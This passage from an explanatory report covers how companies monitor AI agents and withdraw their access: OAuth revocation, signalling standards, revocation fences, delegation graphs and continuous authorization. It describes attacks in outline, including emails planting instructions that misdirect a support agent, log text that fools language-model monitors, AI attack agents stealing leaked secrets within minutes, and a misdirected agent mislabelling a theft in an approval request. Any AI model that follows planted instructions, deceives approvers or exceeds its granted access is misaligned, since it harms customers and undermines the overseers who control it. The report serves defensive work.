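A monitor also has to return an answer that other software can use. In Henshaw and Karmakar's main test, GPT-OSS 20B returned 53 unusable answers out of 75, although 21 of the 22 usable ones were correct. It returned 46 unusable answers in each of two repeats. If the software treats an unusable answer as "normal", the monitor can miss attacks. AlignmentCheck treats it as an alarm, which adds false alarms. In the AgentDojo test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to answer 174 times, and each refusal counted as a flag. Leaving out the refusals lowered the share of normal runs flagged from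 3.8% to 2.8%. Retrying, then applying a simple fixed rule if the retry fails, would avoid some of these errors.

### What the monitor reads

A monitor that reads the content of calls also reads text written by outsiders. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey, 2026) warns that log text can mislead a language model that reads it, and recommends treating raw logs as hostile input. Even with the strongest defence in that study, the average success rate of such attacks was 11.8%, down from 26.6%, so a company shouldn't let a language model's verdict alone close an alarm.

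The same content includes customers' personal data. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) created 1,000 fictional users, each with 17 personal attributes, and had an agent carry out four tasks for each of them. They asked language models to guess the attributes from the tool calls alone. The models were right 26.25% of the time, compared with 17.97% when they guessed without any data. Linking each user's four tasks raised the figure to 32.77%. Most of the information came from the tools' inputs and results, and much less came from the tools' names and order. The models guessed specific identifiers correctly only 35 times in 16,000.

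The support agent's log is more sensitive than that because customers' details appear in the text itself and don't have to be guessed. If the retailer uses an outside company's model as its monitor, it sends that company its customers' correspondence. It could instead send only the names and order of the calls. The monitor could then detect an agent reading 118 tickets in a row, but not a reply that went to the wrong customer. The retailer could also replace each address with a code that stays the same throughout a task. The monitor could then check that a reply went back to the sender without learning who the sender was.

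## Withdrawing access while an agent is working

Suppose a monitor detects at 3:12 a.m. that the support agent has read 118 old tickets and is saving them to a file. If an employee did this, security staff would end her session, disable her account and call her in the morning. The agent has no session to end, so the retailer has to revoke tokens and permissions and stop unfinished work in several places.

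### What has to be cut

| What the retailer has to cut | What continues if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| Access tokens | calls to each service until its token expires, up to an hour later |
| Refresh tokens | new access tokens, possibly for months |
| Client secret or private key | new access tokens wherever the agent signs in as itself |
| Grant | new tokens the next time someone connects the agent, often without a new consent page |
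| Queued actions | scheduled emails and automatic retries of failed calls |
| Sub-agents | work that the agent delegated, done with other tokens |
| Copies of credentials | access from any computer that holds a copy |

One identity can also hold several tokens at once. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attacker who used a stolen service principal to try more than 100 times to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes. Microsoft observed five tokens issued to that identity, and the attacker used four of them for deletion. Cancelling one of the four would have left the other three working.

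Copies of credentials are the hardest item to find. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, hid nine in a simulated code repository and had an attack agent examine it. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), an article by a GitGuardian employee, reports that the agent found eight in every run where it investigated. A developer had deleted one of those keys in the next change, but the agent could still find it because the repository keeps its history. Deleting a leaked key from a file therefore does little. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) explains that the decisive step is to make the key stop working.

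### Revoking a token

OAuth has a standard procedure for cancelling a token:

1. The agent's software sends the token to the authorization server, with its client secret.
2. The server checks that it issued the token to that program.
3. The server marks the token as invalid. If it is a refresh token, the server should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant, provided it supports this.

Security staff rarely have the token itself, so they usually revoke access through the provider's administration page instead.

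The customer database may keep accepting an access token after the retailer revokes it. Many access tokens are self-contained: each is a signed statement of who holds it, what it permits and when it expires. The database checks the signature and the expiry time without contacting the authorization server. If the support agent renewed its tokens at 3:00 and the retailer revokes them at 3:12, the database will accept the access token until 4:00. In those 48 minutes the agent would make about 96 calls at its normal rate, and a thief with the token could make far more.

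Narrowing a permission takes effect just as slowly. Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents stay fixed once a server has issued it. They propose recording each delegation as a relationship in a database, with conditions such as "expires in 10 seconds", and checking it at every request. Removing the relationship then takes effect at the next request.

The load from such lookups is manageable. The 500 support agents in the earlier example would need about 17 a second. But an outage of the lookup service would stop every agent, so engineers are likely to let services reuse a recent answer. If a service reuses answers for five minutes, a revoked token can keep working for up to five minutes, which is longer than the bulk export at Cloudflare took (less than four).

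### Services that warn one another

Another approach is to keep self-contained tokens and tell each service when it should stop accepting one. Microsoft calls its version continuous access evaluation. For the support agent's mailbox it would work like this:

1. An administrator disables the manager's account or revokes her tokens.
2. Entra notifies the mail service.
3. The agent presents an access token that hasn't expired. The mail service refuses it and sends the agent back to Entra.
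4. Entra applies its current rules and declines to issue another token.

Microsoft allows tokens under this scheme to last up to 28 hours because the mail service no longer relies on expiry alone. But notification can take up to 15 minutes, which is longer than many thefts take. The events that trigger it mostly concern people, such as a changed password or a disabled account. If a customer's email misdirects an agent, none of these events occurs until somebody responds.

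The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets services at different companies do something similar. One service, the transmitter, sends signed messages about security events to another, the receiver. The framework's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events such as a revoked session, a changed credential or a change in what a token permits. A companion profile covers events that affect a whole account, such as the suspected theft of its credential.

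Suppose the retailer's login service sends the mail provider a message that the support agent's credential has changed. The mail provider checks the signature and finds the agent's tokens. It might then cancel them, ask for a new login or ignore the message, because the standard leaves the response to the receiver. The two companies also have to agree beforehand on how to refer to the agent, since the provider can't act on a message about "support-agent" if it knows the agent only by its client identifier.

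Companies remove accounts through a third standard, SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management). When an employee leaves, the HR system records it, and the company's identity service sends each connected application a request to deactivate or delete her account. This works for the support agent's account in the customer database if the retailer created that account through SCIM. It doesn't cover the mailbox, because the agent has a grant there and no account of its own. The standard's basic record types are users and groups, so a company has to register an agent as a user or extend the standard.

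SCIM is also too slow for an emergency. Microsoft's provisioning service normally runs about every 40 minutes. Deleting the agent's account also doesn't cancel a self-contained token unless the database checks that the account still exists.

### Work that outlives its permission

Suppose the retailer cancels the agent's current task, revokes its tokens and sees the program exit. At 3:10, however, the agent had already queued a refund with the payment service for 6 a.m. The payment service doesn't check the agent's token again, so the refund still goes out.

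Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, build a procedure around such cases. They want to establish that nothing can still happen on the strength of a withdrawn permission. Applied to the retailer, it has five steps:

1. A central ledger gives each permission a version number. To withdraw the manager's permission, the ledger moves it from, say, version 7 to version 8. From then on nobody can issue a token or delegate work under version 7.
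2. Every service that can carry out an action puts up a fence, a rule that refuses any new action depending on version 7.
3. Each service lists what it still holds under version 7, such as queue entries, scheduled jobs and credentials that the agent obtained for others. It closes each item, or records that it accepted the action before the fence went up.
4. The services compare the messages they have sent each other. Two queues can both be empty while a message is travelling between them.
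5. A coordinator reports that the permission is dead, that something is still live, or that it can't tell. Running out of time never counts as success.

Zhu and Wang tested the procedure on scripted event sequences without an outside provider. In two runs where they only cancelled the task, a late action still went through. It also went through when they changed the version number but added no fence. With both in place, the late action failed, even after a restart.

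An outside mail provider probably wouldn't offer such a fence or a list of pending work, so the coordinator would have to report the outcome as unknown. The procedure also doesn't undo completed actions, such as an email sent at 3:11.

### Agents that work for several people

A sub-agent may work for more than one person. Suppose the retailer has a translation agent that both the support agent and the marketing manager use:

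```
support manager   → support agent → invoice agent
                    support agent → translation agent
marketing manager → translation agent
```

The retailer now withdraws the support manager's delegation to the support agent. If it cancels everything below the support agent, marketing loses its translations. If it cancels only the support agent, the invoice agent keeps working under authority that has been withdrawn.

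*VERA* (2026) defines exactly who should lose access. G is the graph of delegations, e is the one that the company withdraws, and reach(G) is the set of agents that some person's authority reaches:

```
revoked = reach(G) − reach(G without e)
```

Here reach(G) contains the support, invoice and translation agents. Without the withdrawn delegation, it contains only the translation agent, so the support and invoice agents lose their access.

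In replayed test cases, *VERA* confirmed all 500 results it checked. It kept access in all 320 cases where a shared agent had another valid path, whereas a rule that cancels the whole branch cut off the agent every time. A rule limited to agents that one company deployed withdrew too little access, because it missed descendants in other organisations.

The formula assumes that any one path is enough. If a supplier payment needs approval from two managers, losing either one should block it. Zhu and Wang handle this by recording which combinations of people are sufficient for each piece of work. They also point out a problem with shared agents. The translation agent may still have letters queued for the support agent, and it shouldn't send them just because marketing still trusts it. Each letter must be either cancelled or explicitly transferred to the marketing manager's authority, if that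 authority covers it.

Either method needs a complete graph. If the support agent once copied its database password into the translation agent's settings, no delegation records that access, so the formula can't find it.

### Recomputing permissions as conditions change

All these mechanisms start when somebody decides to withdraw access. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes software that makes this decision itself, continuously, while the agent works. Under this proposal, a company bases an agent's permissions on evidence, such as test results. If the evidence no longer fits the circumstances, the permissions should shrink, even if the agent hasn't changed.

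The software derives the agent's current permissions as follows:

1. A person sets a ceiling, the most that the agent may ever do.
2. The software collects evidence and keeps each item only if it is valid and applicable. A signed test report may be perfectly valid but not apply, because it concerns an earlier model.
3. It works out which claims the remaining evidence supports, for example "the agent merges records reliably".
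4. It applies the company's policy to those claims and to current conditions. The result can restrict the agent's actions, its spending limits or the steps that need approval, but it can never exceed the ceiling.
5. If the result differs from the previous one, the software raises a version number by one. If it is the same, the number stays put.

In symbols, with X for current conditions, E for the evidence that passed step 2, C for the claims and P for the policy:

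```
permissions = F(ceiling, X, E, C, P)
permissions ≤ ceiling
version = version + 1, if permissions changed
```

An agent can regain permissions as well as lose them. The version number rises in both cases, so it doesn't indicate how much the agent may do.

Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that a company tested in calm markets and lets trade on its own. The agent gets approval for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. Before it reaches the broker, a severe disruption hits the market, so the tests no longer apply. The software lowers the agent's trading limit and moves to version 42. The queued order still carries the number 41 when it arrives at the enforcement point, the program that controls access to the broker. The enforcement point refuses it, and the agent has to apply again under the new limit.

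Nobody edited a policy or revoked a token in this example, so a system that reacted only to those events would have let the order through. The same mechanism would also work for a model update at the retailer. If the support agent had been tested only with the old model, then on the day of the update it would lose permission to merge records, and the software would refuse any pending merges. New tests could restore the permission.

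Some conditions affect a single action. If the manager approves one merge and then changes her mind, the agent's general permissions do not change. Shajari adds an optional second version number for such conditions, so the enforcement point can refuse that merge without affecting anything else.

The version number can change between the check and the action. The enforcement point might confirm that version 41 is current and send the order just as version 42 takes effect. To prevent this, the service that carries out the action has to check the version and make the change in a single step, for example by writing to the database only if the version is still 41. Many outside services don't offer this.

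Shajari tested the proposal in one simulated trading setting, using scripted scenarios that covered refusing anything not explicitly permitted, shrinking and restoring permissions, applying different policies and ignoring irrelevant changes. The software also rejected outdated orders at a local gateway before they reached a simulated broker. These tests show that the program follows its design, but not that the design works in other fields. Shajari didn't test the stronger protection that joins the check to the action.

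The scenarios also reveal little about whether the software would detect a change in practice. Somebody has to declare in advance which evidence each permission depends on. If nobody recorded that permission to merge depends on the model, a model update leaves the number at 41. A stolen token doesn't change the number either, unless a monitor reports the theft as a change in conditions. The software would also let the agent merge the father's and son's records, because the agent had current permission to edit both.

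### Five minutes

The strongest argument for letting software withdraw access without waiting for a person comes from the speed of recent attacks. On 5 November 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reported that attackers were using ARTEX, an open-source AI framework for testing security, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. Agents working for the attackers then used the compromised applications inside the victims' organisations. In one case, the agent took five minutes from the start of its search to the first theft:

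1. The agent searched public code on GitHub and found an application's client secret.
2. It signed in to Entra as that application's service principal. There was no second factor to get past.
3. It requested data from Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and keys. The requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface.
4. About 28 seconds later it tried the right version, and the copying began.

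Help Net Security attributes this case to ARTEX, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general. Infobae notes that it is a single case, not an average. The FBI gave a longer time for some ARTEX intrusions, under three hours from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access.

Other attacks have been similarly fast. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data*, an attacker with AI help queried an internet provider's subscriber records seven minutes after the first detected activity. Within 13 minutes the attacker had installed remote-control programs on three more servers. When the victim's systems blocked direct outbound connections, the attacker set up a relay within minutes. If a company cuts one route at a time, the attacker may therefore be able to open another each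 time.

Victims have been much slower. Cloudflare learned of its data theft six days after the export, and a thief had METR's key for three weeks. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes an ARTEX case at Barracuda, a security company, that spread to about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected it. These figures measure how long a theft went unnoticed, not how long a person takes to answer an alarm.

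Even a fast response to an alert may come too late. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* describes a hypothetical security team that meets its target of acknowledging every alert within five minutes, but the data is gone by then. If the retailer's monitor took one minute to raise the alarm, and the engineer on call took five to answer and ten to understand the logs, she would act after 16 minutes.

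However, attackers often spend much longer preparing. The attacker who deleted the storage accounts had first explored the victim's systems for about 15.5 hours with another stolen identity, making more than 300 successful requests. The thief at Cloudflare also spent days exploring before the bulk export. An alarm during the exploration would have given a person plenty of time to investigate. The retailer needs automatic action mainly for the final steps, such as bulk copying, deletion or sending data out.

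### What a wrong stop costs

Automatic action will sometimes stop an agent that is doing its job. At 30 emails an hour, a stop from 3 a.m. until the manager arrives at 9 delays 180 customers. A simple rule weighs this against the harm:

```
stop if  p × L > (1 − p) × C
that is, if  p > C / (C + L)
```

Here p is the chance that the alarm is real, L is the loss that stopping would prevent, and C is the cost of stopping by mistake. Suppose a theft would cost the retailer $50,000. A half-hour pause costs $200, so it is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 0.4% chance of being real. Revoking all access until morning costs $3,000, so it is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 6%. In the earlier invented example, one in 89 volume alerts and one in five allowlist alerts were real. The retailer's software could reasonably pause the agent on either kind of alert, but should revoke its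 access only on an allowlist alert.

The calculation leaves out tasks that the agent has half finished. For example, the agent might merge two customer records by copying the orders, copying the addresses and then deleting the duplicate. If the software stops it after the first step, the same orders appear under two customers. An interrupted refund is worse, because the agent might send the money, lose its access before receiving the confirmation, and send it again after the restart. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a missing acknowledgement can leave it unclear whether an operation happened, and that a retry can repeat it.

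Engineers can prepare for interrupted tasks. The payment service can give each refund a unique number and ignore a second request with the same number. The database can treat all the steps of a merge as a single change that happens either completely or not at all. Letting the agent finish its current task before stopping would also avoid the problem, but a misdirected agent would then finish the attack.

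An outsider could also abuse the alarm. If any email containing a planted instruction stops the support agent, anyone can shut down the retailer's customer service by sending one email an hour. The software should therefore set that email aside and stop only the work connected with it. Because each email is handled under a separate identity, as described earlier, the retailer can do this by revoking that task's token.

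### Narrow, ask, pause, revoke

Between doing nothing and cutting everything, the retailer has several choices:

| Response | What the support agent can still do | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow its permissions | answer customers, without editing records | the agent overreached in one kind of action |
| Require approval | everything, but sensitive actions wait for a person | the alarm is weak and the action is hard to undo |
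| Pause | nothing until somebody resumes it | a planted instruction may have misdirected the agent |
| Revoke | nothing until somebody creates new credentials | an outsider may have its token |

Narrowing an agent's access disrupts its work least. Eurasia Review argues that the service holding the data should refuse requests outside the agreed task, without first working out whether the cause is a mistake, a theft or an AI agent. The customer database could refuse to show the support agent a record unrelated to the email it is answering. The agent's existing token doesn't change, so the database or a gateway in front of it has to apply the narrower rule until the agent renews the token. A thief would still have the remaining permissions.

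Requiring approval means reaching a person who isn't at a screen. An OpenID standard called CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication) describes how:

1. The agent asks the authorization server for a token, naming the manager and the permission it needs. It can add a short message, such as "Merge customers 20417 and 20418".
2. The server returns a request number and an expiry time, then sends a notification to the manager's phone.
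3. She reads the message, confirms her identity on the phone, and approves or refuses.
4. The agent checks back with the server, or the server notifies it. If she approved, the agent receives the token.

If an approval request arrives while the approver is asleep, it expires. The safe rule is for the agent to leave the action undone and continue with other emails. If 1% of the agent's 720 daily emails needed approval, the approver would receive about seven requests a day, two or three of them during an eight-hour night.

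Like the device-code login that EvilTokens exploited, CIBA separates the person's approval from the program's request. The agent also writes the message the person reads, so a misdirected agent could describe a data theft as a routine merge. The server or a gateway should write the description from the actual call instead. Too many requests would also lead people back to clicking "allow" out of habit.

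A pause holds the agent's calls at a gateway but leaves its credentials in place. Resuming takes one click, so a false alarm causes little disruption. But a pause doesn't stop a thief who has copied the token and calls the mail provider directly. Revoking the credentials stops the thief, but if the agent was following an instruction planted in an email, it may read the same email after restarting with new credentials and do the same thing again. Staff have to remove the email first.

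If the retailer does revoke everything, the order matters, and staff should cut the source of new tokens early:

1. Block the agent's identity at every service that allows it, which stops most calls at once.
2. Disable the client secret or key, so that nobody can use it to obtain new tokens.
3. Revoke the refresh tokens and the grants, and any access tokens that the server can cancel.
4. Stop the agents that depended on this one, and cancel or reassign its queued work.
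5. Replace every credential that the agent could read, including passwords in its files.
6. Search each service's log for calls made under the agent's identity after the block. Any successful call shows that staff missed something.
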